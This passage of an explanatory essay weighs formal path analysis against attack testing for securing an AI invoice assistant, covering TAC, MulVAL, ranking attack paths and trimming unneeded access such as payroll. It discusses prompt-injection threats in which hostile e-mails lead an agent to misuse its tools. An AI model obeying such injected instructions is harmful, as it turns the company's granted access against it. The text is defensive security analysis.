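(The paper gives TAC's miss rate on the Bishop Fox cases with ten questions as 3%, but it found 23 of the 31, so it missed 26%.)

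Any route that TAC finds is real, provided the answers to its queries are correct and its model of AWS is right. If it finds none, a route may still exist that depends on information it didn't query. Like a red team, TAC can therefore miss routes, even though it doesn't attack anything.

The two real cases are the most impressive because all three existing scanners missed them, but there are only two. Each Bishop Fox case has at most 27 possible questions, so asking 20 covers most of them. The artificial cases can't show whether TAC finds routes that all three scanners miss, because Hu and colleagues kept a case only if at least one of the scanners had found a route in it. A program also answered the questions in place of real customers, who might refuse to answer the most important ones.

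### Is a hostile model too pessimistic?

The blog post *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* calls the assumption of a fully hostile model "almost too conservative". Some of the paths found under this assumption may require outputs that no real model would give, and an engineer may find it hard to tell these paths from genuine flaws.

When there are many findings, they need to be prioritized. In Sommestad and Sandström's test, MulVAL produced almost 500,000 attack paths for eight networks. One way to rank paths is to count the assumptions each one needs. Paths that work while every service behaves normally come first, then those that need one compromised service, then those that need two. This ranking doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

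Whether to close a path also depends on how much the assistant needs the access. It doesn't need payroll, so the company loses almost nothing by removing that access, even if no model would ever have used it. But the assistant would be useless without e-mail. For access like that, the attack success rate is a better guide to whether the risk is acceptable, though the rate can change with the next model, as it did in AISI's simulations.

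The post recommends that most companies describe their agents, tools and permissions as a graph, and repeatedly search it for paths from untrusted sources to powerful tools. This is less ambitious than proving a whole system correct, and close to what the invoice company does when it recomputes the reach set. But the search still assumes that the model will pass on whatever it receives, so it would raise many of the same false alarms.

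### Choosing invariants and paying for the work

An analysis can show that the assistant can reach a bucket, but not whether it should. Someone who knows the business has to decide that, and may forget something. Ou and colleagues point out that MulVAL can also run without a policy and list who can access what. If the invoice company sent such a list to the owner of each bucket, the payroll department would probably object to finding the assistant on its list, even if the engineers had not thought of payroll.

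The work doesn't have to be expensive. MulVAL needed only about 1,000 lines of new code because it reused existing scanners and databases of flaws. The invoice assistant has four connections, so an engineer could work out its first reach set on paper. The attack tests are likely to cost more over time, since the company has to repeat some of them for every new model. Removing access reduces that cost, because once no path leads to payroll, the testers don't need to send thousands of hostile e-mails to learn whether the latest model would obey one.
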